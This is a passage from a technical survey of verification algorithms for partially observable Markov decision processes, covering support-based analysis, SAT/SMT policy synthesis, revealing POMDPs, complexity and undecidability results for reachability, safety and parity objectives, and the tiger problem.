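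The decision-diagram method considers every support, so it finds all the winning ones. But it checks for paths between supports without tracking the hidden state, so it can also classify a losing support as winning, as in the model where looking never reveals s₂. Junges and colleagues treat the support MDP as equivalent to the original problem, but the two are not equivalent in general. In their benchmarks, however, the method found the same region as their other algorithm, which does track the hidden state.

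### Searching for a small policy

Many models have winning policies that are far simpler than the worst case requires. In the look example, the agent needs only its latest observation. It looks if it has learned nothing, and plays a or b once it knows the state. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies search for such policies without constructing any supports. They express the problem as a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds true/false values that satisfy the formula or proves that none exist.

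The formula has three kinds of variable:

- A(o, x) is true if the policy may play action x after observation o.
- C(s) is true if the environment can reach state s under the policy.
- P(s, j) is true if the policy can lead from s to the goal in at most j steps.

The formula requires the policy to have at least one action for each observation. It makes C true for the starting states and for every state the policy might reach from them. Whenever C(s) is true, P(s, k) must also be true, where k is a limit the user chooses. A policy that might enter a bad state fails this last condition, because no path leads from an absorbing bad state to the goal. The formula needs no probabilities, because a memoryless policy wins exactly when every state it can reach has a path to the goal.

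This encoding needs one fixed observation per state, so we split s₁ and s₂ as we did the states of the tiger problem, with one copy for before the agent knows the state and one for after. With the goal and the disaster, that gives six states. For k = 1 the formula has no solution, because before a successful look only a and b can reach the goal in one step, and each might lead to disaster. For k = 2 the solver finds the policy described above. A limit equal to the number of states is always enough, but a much smaller one often works.

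If the latest observation is not enough to choose actions, the user can give the policy a fixed number μ of memory states, and the formula tracks each combination of hidden state and memory state. For a fixed μ the problem is NP-complete, so a program can check a proposed policy quickly, but finding one may take a long time. The method is complete only for policies of that size, so if the solver proves that no policy with two memory states wins, there may still be one with three that does.

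Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies compared their method with a program that builds the supports explicitly, limiting each run to 30 minutes. In their Hallway problems, a robot that sees only the walls next to it must cross a grid with traps. On an 11 × 8 grid with 3,573 states, the explicit program took 129 seconds. The SAT solver took 0.1 seconds to show that no memoryless policy wins and 0.6 seconds to find a winning policy with two memory states. The explicit program ran out of time on every larger grid, while the SAT solver solved grids of up to 29 × 20, the largest of which had 39,273 states and took 1,157 seconds. These solver times exclude the construction of the formula. On a problem with nine rocks to sample and 25,173 states, the difference was smaller, at 197 seconds against 79.

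### Building on policies already found

The user of this method has to guess how much memory the policy needs and how long its paths may be. Junges and colleagues avoid both guesses by combining simple policies into more complicated ones. They illustrate the idea with a small maze:

```
1   2   3   4   5
6       7       8
9      10      11
```

The goal is square 10, and squares 9 and 11 are bad. The agent sees only which directions are open, so squares 6, 7 and 8 look alike. An agent that might be in 6 or 8 has to go north, but it has to go south when it later reaches 7, and no memoryless policy can do both.

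From {1, 5}, however, a memoryless policy wins. At 1 and 5 it moves towards the middle. Squares 2 and 4 also look alike, so it moves east or west at random there and reaches 3 almost surely. It then goes south at 3 and again at 7.

Once the program has found this policy, it adds a new action, called a *shortcut*, that means "follow this policy from now on". In the formula, the shortcut leads straight to the goal from the states where the policy wins, and to a bad state from all others. The solver can now find a simple policy for {6, 8}, which is to go north and then take the shortcut. The combined policy has memory, though, because the agent has to remember that it has taken the shortcut. Later rounds can use the combined policy as a shortcut too. Shortcuts never turn a losing support into a winning one, because the agent could already follow the policies they stand for.

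Each round can add large supports to the region. The union of two winning supports may be losing, as in the two-loop model, but if the same policy wins from both, it also wins from their union. The solver finds one policy that wins from every state where C(s) is true, so all such states with the same observation form a winning support. As with pure safety, the program stores only the largest winning supports.

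To avoid a limit on path length, the formula gives each state a rank, which can be any real number. From each state, the policy must have some chance of moving to one of lower rank, unless the agent has reached the goal or takes a shortcut. Comparing ranks requires an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with arithmetic. The program also uses a graph search to make some easy additions to the region, and it reuses most of the formula from one round to the next.

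Every region the program finds along the way is correct, so the user can stop it at any time. But the method is not complete. It stops when no policy of the simple form it searches for adds a new support, even though some remaining supports might be winning with a policy that needs more memory before its first shortcut. Adding memory states to the model would make the method complete, but the formula could become exponentially large.

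### Sizes and running times

Junges and colleagues tested the methods on twelve problems, using a laptop and limiting each run to 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The table gives the times in seconds for seven of them. In Rocks, a robot must collect a valuable rock without picking up a dangerous one. In Refuel, a rover must cross a grid without running out of energy. In Evade, a robot must escape a faster pursuer, and in Avoid, a robot must keep away from patrols. In Obstacle, a robot must find the exit of a grid with traps, but sees only whether it is on a trap or at the exit.

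| Problem | States | Supports | Decision diagrams | SAT, best settings | Shortcuts, first policy | Shortcuts, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, 4 × 4 | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 400 | 120 | 17 | 19 |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | out of time | out of time | 226 | 753 |
| Refuel, 7 × 7 | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | out of memory | under 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Evade, 7 × 7 | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | out of time | 270 | 576 | 613 |
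| Avoid, 7 × 7 | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | out of time | 53 | 40 | 745 |
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 6 | 1 | under 1 | 2 |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | out of memory | 195 | under 1 | 30 |

The number of states doesn't predict difficulty well. The larger Obstacle problem has only 65 states, but almost all of them look alike, so it has as many supports as an Avoid problem with 13,021 states. Decision diagrams worked on only three of the twelve problems. The SAT method's competitive times in the table are for runs where the best memory size and path limit were already known. With two memory states and a limit of 30 steps throughout, it failed on eight of the twelve problems. The shortcut method finished on all twelve and doesn't need these settings.

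A user who wants only one winning policy can stop the shortcut method early. The full run gives a much larger region, which is useful for restricting a learning agent no more than necessary. On the Avoid problem in the table, the region grew from 6.9 × 10¹⁰ supports when the method found its first policy to 2.9 × 10¹⁷ at the end.

For still larger models, Carr and colleagues split the environment into parts and compute a region for each. Each part also includes the states just beyond its border, which the program treats as absorbing so that it can account for where the agent might leave. If all 64 squares of an 8 × 8 grid look alike, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible supports. Splitting the grid into four quadrants of 16 squares reduces the total to 262,140, not counting the border states. The program must still coordinate the parts when the agent might be in more than one. With this method,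 Carr and colleagues kept agents safe in environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle.

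## Two small models where supports give the wrong answer

Supports are enough to decide whether an agent can stay safe almost surely and, when combined with the hidden state, whether it can reach a goal almost surely. They are unreliable when the agent only needs to succeed with positive probability, or when the objective concerns what happens repeatedly during a run. Two models with a single action each show how this happens. The agent has nothing to decide in either model, so any wrong answer comes from the supports alone.

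### A chain that stays safe half the time

The first model comes from Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger and has four states. State 0 leads to state 1 or state 2. State 1 leads back to itself or to state 3, and states 2 and 3 are absorbing. State 3 is bad. The agent can recognise state 3 but cannot tell states 0, 1 and 2 apart. Each random move has probability 1/2 here, though any positive probabilities give the same result.

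A run that enters state 2 stays safe forever, and a run that enters state 1 almost surely ends in state 3, so the probability of staying safe is 1/2.

In the support MDP, by contrast, the agent has probability 0 of staying safe. The first step leads from {0} to {1, 2}. After that, the support becomes {3} if the agent sees the bad state and stays {1, 2} otherwise. The move from {1, 2} to {3} has a fixed positive probability, so it eventually happens with probability 1.

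The table compares the two calculations. The last column keeps the probability of moving to {3} fixed at 1/4, its true value on the first occasion.

| Steps since reaching state 1 or 2 | Belief in state 1, if still safe | Chance that the next step is bad | Still safe, true probability | Still safe, support MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
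| 2 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.625 | 0.563 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.563 | 0.422 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.056 |

Every safe step makes state 1 less likely, so the danger shrinks towards zero, fast enough that half of the runs stay safe. The support stays the same, so it doesn't reflect this change. The same kind of shrinking probability made the support MDP too optimistic when an agent looked repeatedly for a state it could never identify, but here it makes the support MDP too pessimistic.

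### Finding a state that is safe for certain

Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger repair the method by dividing the problem in two:

1. Solve the support game for almost-sure safety, and list every state s for which {s} is winning. From these states, an agent that knew where it was could stay safe for ever.
2. Search the graph of states for a path that leads from the starting state to a listed state without passing through a bad one.

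In the chain, the first step lists state 2 but not state 0 or 1, and the second step finds the path from 0 to 2. In a model with choices, the agent plays the actions along the path and then behaves as if it had reached the end. It is right with positive probability, but it may be wrong and never find out.

No other way of staying safe exists. Suppose that no path leads to a listed state. Then every state that the run can reach is losing in the support game, even for an agent that knows it is there. If the model has n states, the game has fewer than 2ⁿ supports, so under any policy the run enters a bad state within 2ⁿ steps with at least some fixed probability p. The probability of surviving k such periods is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero. (The published proof allows only n steps instead of 2ⁿ. That is too few for models such as the clock made of prime-length loops, but the argument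 works with the larger number.)

The first step takes exponential time in general, and Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger prove that the whole problem is EXPTIME-complete.

Finding out how likely the agent is to stay safe is harder. No algorithm can decide in general whether the best probability reaches a given threshold. But Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2026) show in *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* that an algorithm can approximate this probability to any desired precision, using lower and upper bounds that converge. In the chain, the probability of being in state 2 gives a lower bound of 0.5, and the probability of still being safe after ten steps gives an upper bound of 0.5005.

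### A goal that the agent never notices

The second model, from *Revelations*, has two states, q0 and q1. From q0, the environment moves to q1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays in q0. State q1 is absorbing, and the agent always receives the same observation.

Suppose first that q1 is the goal. The run gets there in two steps on average, and the probability that it is still in q0 after n steps is 1/2ⁿ, so it reaches the goal almost surely. But because 1/2ⁿ is never zero, the support is {q0, q1} from the first step on, and no support lies inside the goal.

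An algorithm that requires the whole support to lie inside the goal would wrongly report that the agent never succeeds. Accepting any support that contains a goal state would give the wrong answer in other models. If q0 led to q1 or to an identical-looking dead end, each with probability 1/2, the support would contain q1 from the first step on, but half of the runs would never reach q1.

As with the reach-avoid objective, the solution is to track the hidden state and the support together. The model's three such pairs are (q0, {q0}), (q0, {q0, q1}) and (q1, {q0, q1}). Every pair has a path to a pair whose state is q1, so the run reaches the goal almost surely. Zhou and colleagues build a process over such pairs to check the parts of the support MDP where a run can stay for ever. The logical formulas for finding small policies also avoid the mistake, because they have a variable for each hidden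 state.

Requiring the agent to announce its success can change what it can achieve almost surely. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a construction that adds a "claim" action, which leads to a visible success state from the goal and to a visible failure state from anywhere else. The value stays the same because the agent can wait before claiming. But in the two-state model, a claim after n steps is correct with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is always below 1, so the agent cannot almost surely make a correct claim even though it almost surely reaches the goal.

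### Objectives about what keeps happening

Safety and reachability concern whether something ever happens. Three further objectives concern what happens infinitely often:

- Büchi: the run visits goal states infinitely often, as when a robot must keep returning to a charging station.
- coBüchi: the run visits bad states only finitely often, so from some point on it never visits them again.
- Parity: each state has a whole number called its priority, and the largest priority that the run sees infinitely often must be even.

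A Büchi objective is a parity objective with priority 2 for goal states and 1 for all others. A coBüchi objective gives bad states priority 1 and all others 0. With more priorities, parity can express every objective that finite automata on infinite sequences can. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger use the smallest recurring priority instead of the largest, but renumbering the priorities converts one form into the other.

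Now suppose the objective in the two-state model is to visit q1 only finitely often. The run almost surely enters q1 and stays there, so the probability of success is 0. *Revelations* expresses this objective by giving q0 priority 2 and q1 priority 1. Solving the support MDP also requires a priority for {q0, q1}. If that priority is the larger of the two, 2, then the run in the support MDP has priority 2 at every step, and the objective is met almost surely there.

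Taking the smaller priority gives the right answer in this case, but it fails with other numbers:

| Priority of q0 | Priority of q1 | True result | Using the larger priority | Using the smaller priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | fails | succeeds (wrong) | fails |
| 0 | 1 | fails | fails | succeeds (wrong) |
| 1 | 0 | succeeds | fails (wrong) | succeeds |
| 1 | 2 | succeeds | succeeds | fails (wrong) |

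No other rule based on the priorities alone would work either. In the first and last rows, the support contains the same two priorities, 1 and 2, but the true results differ. The true result depends on which states recur. Only q1 recurs, but the support {q0, q1} contains both states forever.

### Which problems an algorithm can solve

Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger combined their own results with earlier ones to settle the complexity of all five objectives:

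| Objective | Almost surely | With positive probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | EXPTIME-complete | NLOGSPACE-complete |
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| coBüchi | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Parity | undecidable | undecidable |

NLOGSPACE-complete problems are about as hard as finding a path in a graph, so a computer can solve them quickly. If the agent could see the state, every problem in the table would take at most polynomial time.

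Each decidable case reduces to whether a risk is exactly zero, which depends only on the support. To meet a Büchi objective almost surely, the agent must always be able to reach the goal almost surely again, so it can never risk losing that ability. To meet a coBüchi objective with positive probability, it needs a path to a state from which it could avoid the bad states almost surely. The method is the same as for positive-probability safety, except that the path may pass through bad states.

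A Büchi objective with positive probability is different, because the agent may take infinitely many risks as long as they shrink quickly enough.

### Waiting before each commitment

Asadi and colleagues describe a small model of such risks, in which the agent observes nothing. The model has two ordinary states, s0 and s1, a success state and an absorbing failure state. *Wait* moves the environment from s0 to s1 with probability 1/2 and has no effect in s1. *Commit* leads from s1 to success and from s0 to failure. From success, either action leads back to s0. The objective is to visit the success state infinitely often.

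After k waits, a commitment succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ᵏ. An agent that always waits ten times has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing on each attempt, but its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 0.00006, and it almost surely fails in the end. If it waits once before the first attempt, twice before the second and so on, its probability of never failing is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … ≈ 0.289

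Starting with ten waits and adding one each time raises this to about 0.998. The value is therefore 1, although no policy attains it. An agent with finite memory can't keep lengthening its waits, so its probability of success is 0. The support doesn't help, because it is {s0, s1} whether the agent has waited once or a thousand times.

The exact probabilities can matter too, as Baier, Bertrand and Größer, in *On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata*, showed in 2008. Let λ be the probability that a wait fails to move the environment from s0 to s1. Consider a policy that makes two attempts with one wait each, then four with two waits each, then eight with three waits each, and so on. The failure probabilities of all these attempts add up to

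2λ + (2λ)² + (2λ)³ + …

This sum is finite if λ is below 1/2 and infinite otherwise. The probability that the policy never fails is about 0.014 when λ = 0.4 and 0 when λ = 0.5. The two models have the same supports and possible transitions.

Baier and colleagues use this sensitivity to prove that positive-probability Büchi objectives are undecidable. They start from a machine that reads a word, changes state at random and then accepts or rejects. For some ε below 1/2, the machine is guaranteed either to accept at least one word with probability above 1 − ε, or to accept no word with probability above ε. No algorithm can always tell which case holds.

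The proof replaces each wait with a word that the agent gives to the machine, and the wait succeeds if the machine accepts the word. A second test checks that the agent doesn't increase its number of waits too quickly. If the machine accepts some word with high probability, a wait fails with probability below ε, and the agent has a schedule that passes both tests. If the machine accepts no word with probability above ε, a wait fails with probability at least 1 − ε, and any schedule slow enough to pass the second test almost surely leads to a failed commitment. An algorithm for Büchi objectives could therefore distinguish the two kinds of machine, which no algorithm can do. Baier and colleagues also prove that almost-sure coBüchi objectives are undecidable.

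### Limiting the agent's memory

These proofs rely on policies with infinite memory, which real controllers don't have. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol show that if the agent may use only finite memory, both problems in the parity row become EXPTIME-complete. With n states and d priorities, an agent that can win with finite memory needs at most 2³ᵈⁿ memory states.

However, remembering the support is not always enough. They give a coBüchi example in which a finite-memory policy wins almost surely, but no policy based only on the current support does, not even a randomized one. Their algorithm therefore has to track more than the ordinary support MDP.

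Requiring the agent to win surely also removes the undecidability, because the probabilities no longer matter. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, show that all five objectives are then EXPTIME-complete. Their result covers models in which the transition probabilities are known only within certain limits and an opponent picks the values at each step. The almost-sure column of the table doesn't change if the opponent can see the state, but almost-sure reachability and Büchi objectives are still open problems if the opponent's view is also partial.

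### POMDPs that reveal their state

*Revelations* restricts the model instead of the agent. A *revelation* is a moment when the support contains only one state. The belief must then give that state probability 1, so the support and the belief contain the same information, and whatever the support left out earlier no longer matters.

A POMDP is *weakly revealing* if, under every policy, infinitely many revelations occur almost surely. For example, a system that keeps resetting at random times is weakly revealing if the agent notices each reset. A POMDP is *strongly revealing* if every possible transition can produce an observation unique to the state it reaches. Every strongly revealing POMDP is also weakly revealing. A program can check the strong property in polynomial time by going through the transitions, but *Revelations* proves that checking the weak one is EXPTIME-complete.

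Neither of the two small models has even the weak property. Suppose we change both so that each move reveals the new state with probability 0.05. In the two-state model, the support eventually becomes {q1}, which has priority 1, so the support MDP correctly shows that the run fails. In the chain, the support can now go from {1, 2} to {2}, so the support MDP correctly shows that the run can stay safe.

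In a strongly revealing POMDP, an algorithm can decide almost-sure winning for every parity objective by giving each support the largest priority among its states and solving the support MDP. The problem is EXPTIME-complete. In a weakly revealing POMDP, the same method works for priorities 0, 1 and 2, which cover Büchi and coBüchi objectives, but with priorities 1, 2 and 3 the problem is undecidable.

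A variant of the waiting model shows why. A wrong commitment is no longer final. It visits a state of priority 3, and a right commitment visits a state of priority 2. All other states have priority 1. Each wait also sends the environment back to the start with probability 1/2, and the agent can tell when this happens. To win, the agent must make infinitely many right commitments and only finitely many wrong ones.

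The agent can do this by waiting until it has had n uninterrupted waits in a row before its nth commitment, which is then wrong with probability 1/2ⁿ. These probabilities add up to 1, so the agent makes one wrong commitment on average over the infinite run, and almost surely only finitely many. The waiting becomes very long, however, with ten uninterrupted waits in a row taking 2,046 steps on average. After each commitment, the support contains both the right and the wrong outcome, so its largest priority is 3, and therefore no policy can win in the support MDP.

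Revelations can also help with analyzing POMDPs that don't have them. An engineer can add a small chance of revealing the state after each move. The agent can ignore this extra information and do everything it could before, so if no policy wins almost surely in the changed model, none does in the original. But an almost-surely winning policy in the changed model doesn't guarantee that the original has one, as the tiger problem shows.

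### The revealing tiger and deep reinforcement learning

In the revealing version of the episodic tiger problem, listening gives the correct side with probability 0.8, the wrong side with probability 0.15, and a special report that proves where the tiger is with probability 0.05. No policy gets the prize almost surely in the original problem, but here the agent can do so by listening until it hears the special report, which takes 20 attempts on average, and then opening the door without the tiger.

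*Revelations* compares the policy from the support MDP with three standard deep reinforcement learning methods, A2C, DQN and PPO, which train a neural network by trial and error. The networks received the current support as input and trained for 10,000 steps with default settings, a reward of 100 for each good event and a penalty of 1 for each bad one. The comparison measured the time since the last bad event that no later good event had made up for, over 500 simulated runs of 500 steps. None of the three methods matched the support-based policy, even after moderate tuning of the rewards and settings. But 10,000 steps is very little training for such methods, so they might match it with longer training.

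### The best probability in a revealing POMDP

Asadi and colleagues extend the results for strongly revealing POMDPs from almost-sure winning to the highest possible probability of winning. They find the states from which an agent that knows its state can meet the parity objective almost surely. The value of the objective is the highest probability with which the agent can reach one of these states and know that it has done so. In the revealing version of the chain, state 2 is the only such state, and the agent reaches it and eventually learns that it has with probability 1/2.

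They prove that an algorithm can approximate the value in exponential time, and that there is always a policy that attains it. If the value is 1, the agent can therefore win almost surely, which it cannot do in the waiting model.

The algorithm computes how many steps to consider, then calculates backwards from the last one, rounding each belief to the nearest point on a grid. The general bound on the number of steps is far too large to be practical. For the revealing tiger and an error of 0.01, it is about 140 billion steps, but an agent that listens at most 90 times and then guesses succeeds with probability above 0.99.

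### Certified probabilities for temporal-logic tasks

Engineers often state such objectives in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". A program can translate an LTL formula into an automaton and combine it with the POMDP, which turns the task into a Büchi objective on a larger model. The highest probability of meeting this objective is uncomputable in general, but Zhou and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound on it.

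Their method searches for supports from which the agent can win almost surely. If the current support contains one of these winning supports, the agent can act as if the true state were in that smaller set, and it succeeds with at least the probability that the belief assigns to the set. In one example, the agent must visit either of two goal states infinitely often and always avoid two bad states. The planner finds a policy that leads to a belief of 0.8 on a winning state and 0.2 on a bad one, which guarantees a success probability of at least 0.8. An earlier method by Bouton and colleagues assigned rewards to each state separately. It computed a success probability of 1 for the same task, but its policy never succeeded.

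The guaranteed bound can be far below the true value. In the waiting model, no support is almost-surely winning, so the bound is 0 although the true value is 1.

The planner can also return a probability well below the best achievable one. On a 50 × 50 grid with traps, Zhou and colleagues obtained a probability of 0.530 for visiting a goal infinitely often and only 0.334 for reaching it once, both without entering a trap. Any run that meets the first objective also meets the second, so the best probability for the second must be at least as high. The second objective needs a larger automaton, which gave the planner more states to search. On a 120 × 120 grid, the probabilities fell to 0.058 and 0.000.

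## Reaching the goal with a given probability

Success with probability 1 is often more than an engineer needs. A robot that reaches its goal with probability 0.95 may be good enough, and if no policy achieves that, the engineer will want to know how close the best one comes. The answers depend on the full belief, not only on which states are possible. No algorithm can even approximate the best probability of reaching the goal in every POMDP, but an algorithm can approximate the best probability of staying safe.

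### The one-shot tiger

In the one-shot tiger problem, where opening a door ends the game, the agent can listen until it has heard one report d more times than the other, then open a door. The table shows how its chance of winning the prize and the average amount of listening grow with d.

| Required lead d | Probability of the prize | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.7 |
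| 3 | 0.995 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.99999997 | 14.3 |

The value is therefore 1, although no policy attains it. Support-based methods show only that success is not certain, which is also true when listening is useless and the value is 0.5. An engineer who requires a success probability of 0.95 needs to distinguish these cases, because it is achievable only in the first.

The agent needs only a small counter to carry out any row of the table. Fijalkow and colleagues point out that finite memory is always enough to get as close as desired to a reachability value. A policy that eventually reaches the goal with probability v does so within some number of steps k with probability almost v, so the agent can follow it for k steps and then do anything. Objectives about what happens infinitely often lack this property, as in the model with ever longer waits.

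### Lower bounds without upper bounds

For a fixed number of steps n, a program can compute exactly the best probability of reaching the goal. It lists the finitely many sequences of actions and observations and works backwards from the last step. In the tiger problem, this probability is 0.5 for one action, 0.85 for two and 0.939 for four. As n grows, the probability rises towards the value.

If the value is above 2/3, the program will eventually detect this. If the value is lower, the program runs forever, because it can never rule out that a longer policy does better. To answer "no", it would need upper bounds that also approach the value.

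Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can tell, for every POMDP, whether the value (the supremum over policies of the probability of reaching the goal) is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when it is guaranteed to be one or the other. Fijalkow and colleagues trace this result to work by Condon and Lipton from 1989. Bertrand and colleagues note that 2/3 and 1/3 can be replaced by 1 − ε and ε, for any positive ε below 1/2. As a result, no algorithm for estimating the value can guarantee a smaller maximum error than always answering 0.5, which is never wrong by more than 0.5.

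### Probabilistic automata

The proof uses agents that observe nothing and so can only follow a list of actions chosen in advance, perhaps at random. The POMDP of such an agent is equivalent to a *probabilistic automaton*, which Baier and colleagues also use in their proof about Büchi objectives. The automaton reads words whose letters correspond to actions, and it accepts a word if it is in an accepting state after the last letter. In the POMDP, a final "stop" action leads to the goal from accepting states and to a dead end from all others. The reachability value is therefore the supremum of the acceptance probabilities over all words.

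A finite machine cannot count without limit, but it can compare large numbers by chance. Suppose the agent spells out m copies of the letter a followed by n copies of b, and the machine has a coin that lands heads with probability x. The machine can run either of two tests:

- Single test: it tosses the coin once for every letter and succeeds if all tosses are heads, which has probability xᵐ⁺ⁿ.
- Double test: it picks one of the two blocks at random, tosses twice for every letter in that block, and succeeds if all tosses are heads. This has probability (x²ᵐ + x²ⁿ)/2.

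In both tests, the machine needs to store only whether every toss so far was heads. The two probabilities are equal if m = n. Otherwise the double test is more likely to succeed, by a factor of (xᵐ⁻ⁿ + xⁿ⁻ᵐ)/2. With x = 1/16, this factor is at least 8.

This is enough to check a computation of any length. No algorithm can decide in general whether a simple computer with two counters as its only memory ever halts. The agent has to spell out a complete run of such a computer, from start to halt, over and over. The hidden machine checks the instructions directly. To check the counter values after each step, it picks one of the two tests at the start of each repetition and uses it for every comparison in that repetition, skipping a letter where a counter should have changed by one. A repetition counts only if every toss is heads. After two repetitions that count, the agent goes to a dead end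 if both used the double test, and to the goal otherwise.

If the computer halts, the agent can repeat the correct run. Both tests are equally likely to succeed, and the agent reaches the goal with probability 3/4. If the computer never halts, every run the agent spells out contains a mistake. Each repetition that counts used the double test with probability at least 8/9, so the agent reaches the goal with probability at most 1 − (8/9)², or about 0.21. An algorithm that separates values above 2/3 from values below 1/3 would therefore decide whether the computer halts.

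### Deciding whether the value is 1

Gimbert and Oualhadj proved in 2010 that no algorithm can decide whether a reachability value is exactly 1. A small model in which the agent again observes nothing illustrates the difficulty.

At the start of each round, the environment moves to the left or the right side with equal probability. The agent *presses* a button n times and then *commits*. Each press succeeds with probability x on the left side and 1 − x on the right. If every press succeeded, committing leads to the goal from the left side and to a dead end from the right. If any press failed, a new round begins. An agent that repeats this until the game ends reaches the goal with probability

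xⁿ / (xⁿ + (1 − x)ⁿ)

For x = 0.6, the probability of reaching the goal is 0.6 with one press, 0.884 with five and 0.9997 with twenty, so the value is 1. For x = 0.5, the probability is always 0.5. If x is below 0.5, each press lowers the probability, so the agent does best by committing at once, which again gives 0.5. The value therefore jumps from 0.5 to 1 as soon as x exceeds 0.5.

The reduction replaces each press with a word that the agent gives to a probabilistic automaton. The word counts as a successful press on the left side if the automaton accepts it, and on the right side if the automaton rejects it. The value is 1 exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2. An algorithm that recognised a value of 1 could therefore distinguish automata that accept some word with probability above 2/3 from those that accept no word with probability above 1/3, which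 no algorithm can do.

Almost-sure reachability remains decidable, so an algorithm can determine whether some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, but not whether policies can come arbitrarily close to 1. Asadi and colleagues note that this second problem stays undecidable when the agent is restricted to finite memory, although the restriction makes almost-sure parity objectives decidable. The restriction does not change the value, because finite-memory policies can already come arbitrarily close to it.

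### A safety value of 1 is always attained

Safety behaves differently on two of the four basic questions:

| Question | Reachability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Does some policy succeed with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is the value 1? | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| What is the value, to within a given error? | no algorithm | computable |
| Does some policy reach a given threshold strictly between 0 and 1? | undecidable | undecidable |

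For safety, the questions in the first two rows have the same answer. If no policy stays safe almost surely, then for some fixed p > 0, every policy fails with probability at least p. The value is then at most 1 − p, so it cannot be 1.

The proof uses the algorithm that repeatedly deletes losing supports. If the starting support is losing, the algorithm deletes it in some round k, which is at most 2ⁿ − 1 in a model with n states. Under every policy, some possible run then reaches a bad state within k steps. Let ν be the smallest positive probability with which any action produces a particular next state and observation. If the policy is deterministic, each step of this run has probability at least ν, so the policy fails with probability at least νᵏ. Over k steps, a randomised policy is equivalent to picking a deterministic policy at random, so its failure probability is an average of theirs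 and is also at least νᵏ.

This gives the bound that Bertrand and colleagues use, which is that every policy fails from a known losing state with probability at least ν to the power 2ⁿ − 1. If the agent starts with a belief instead, the bound also includes the smallest positive probability in that belief. For the four-state chain in which half of the runs stay safe, the bound is 1/2¹⁵, or about 0.00003, while the true probability of failure is 0.5. The bound is loose, but the proof only requires it to be positive.

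The tiger problem has no such minimum, because the agent can always lower its risk further by waiting longer before it opens a door. An agent that starts from a losing support for safety, however, risks reaching an unsafe state within 2ⁿ steps, whatever it does.

### Approximating the safety value

Upper bounds on a safety value are easy to compute, since the best probability of staying safe for n steps decreases to the safety value as n grows. Lower bounds that also converge to this value are difficult to find, and Bertrand and colleagues obtain them from supports.

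The algorithm first finds all the winning supports, which are those from which the agent can stay safe almost surely. It then explores the beliefs reachable from the starting belief. It stops exploring a branch if the environment has entered a bad state, or if the belief gives some winning support a probability of at least 1 − ε. In the second case, the agent can act as if the true state were in that support, and it stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε. Counting the whole branch as safe therefore causes an error of at most ε.

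In the four-state chain, the only winning support that matters is {2}. With ε = 1/8, the algorithm stops after three safe steps from state 1 or 2, when the belief in state 2 has reached 0.889. A run gets that far with probability 0.5625, and the algorithm uses this as its estimate of the true value, which is 0.5. With ε = 0.01, the algorithm stops after seven steps and estimates 0.504.

The algorithm works because branches almost surely end. If a belief does not meet the stopping condition, the states with probability at least ε/n have a total probability of at least 1 − ε, so they cannot form a winning support. As shown above, every policy then fails from these states with at least a fixed positive probability. A run that never met the stopping condition would face this risk repeatedly, so it would almost surely fail. For the chain with ε = 1/8, the general formula gives a risk of about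 6 × 10⁻⁴⁹, but the program can stop much sooner than this suggests, as soon as the unfinished branches have a small enough total probability.

The method does not extend to reachability. In the tiger problem, an agent can listen forever without succeeding or failing, so the total probability of the unfinished branches need not decrease.

### Why exact safety thresholds stay undecidable

An algorithm that approximates the safety value produces smaller and smaller intervals around it. If the value is exactly 1/4, no interval is ever small enough to show whether the value is at least 1/4. Models can be built so that determining whether the value is exactly 1/4 would solve an undecidable problem.

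In one such problem, each type of domino has a string of the digits 1 and 2 on its top half and another on its bottom half, and there is an unlimited supply of each type. No algorithm can decide in general whether the dominoes can be placed in an endless row with the same sequence of digits along the top and the bottom.

Suppose the agent lays such a row without observing anything, while a hidden checker reads the digits along the top. At a digit 1, the checker accepts, rejects or moves to the next digit, each with probability 1/3. At a digit 2, it accepts with probability 2/3 and otherwise moves to the next digit. If the top digits begin 1, 2, the checker accepts with probability 1/3 + 2/9 + …, which is the number written 0.12… in base 3. Different digit sequences give different numbers.

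Let t be the number along the top and b the number along the bottom. A modified checker picks one of the two lines at random, and swaps accept and reject if it picked the bottom line. It accepts with probability p = (t + 1 − b)/2, which is 1/2 exactly when the two lines match. Two such checkers run independently, and the environment moves to a bad state unless the first accepts and the second rejects. The agent therefore stays safe with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, with equality only when p = 1/2. So a policy that stays safe with probability at least 1/4 exists exactly when the dominoes allow an endless match.

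### POMDPs that never lose track of a known state

Fijalkow and colleagues describe a class of POMDPs for which an algorithm can approximate the reachability value. A POMDP is *posterior-deterministic* if, for every state, action and observation, there is at most one possible next state. Transitions can still be random, but an agent that knows the current state can work out the next one from its action and observation, so it will always know the state from then on. More generally, the number of states in the belief's support never increases.

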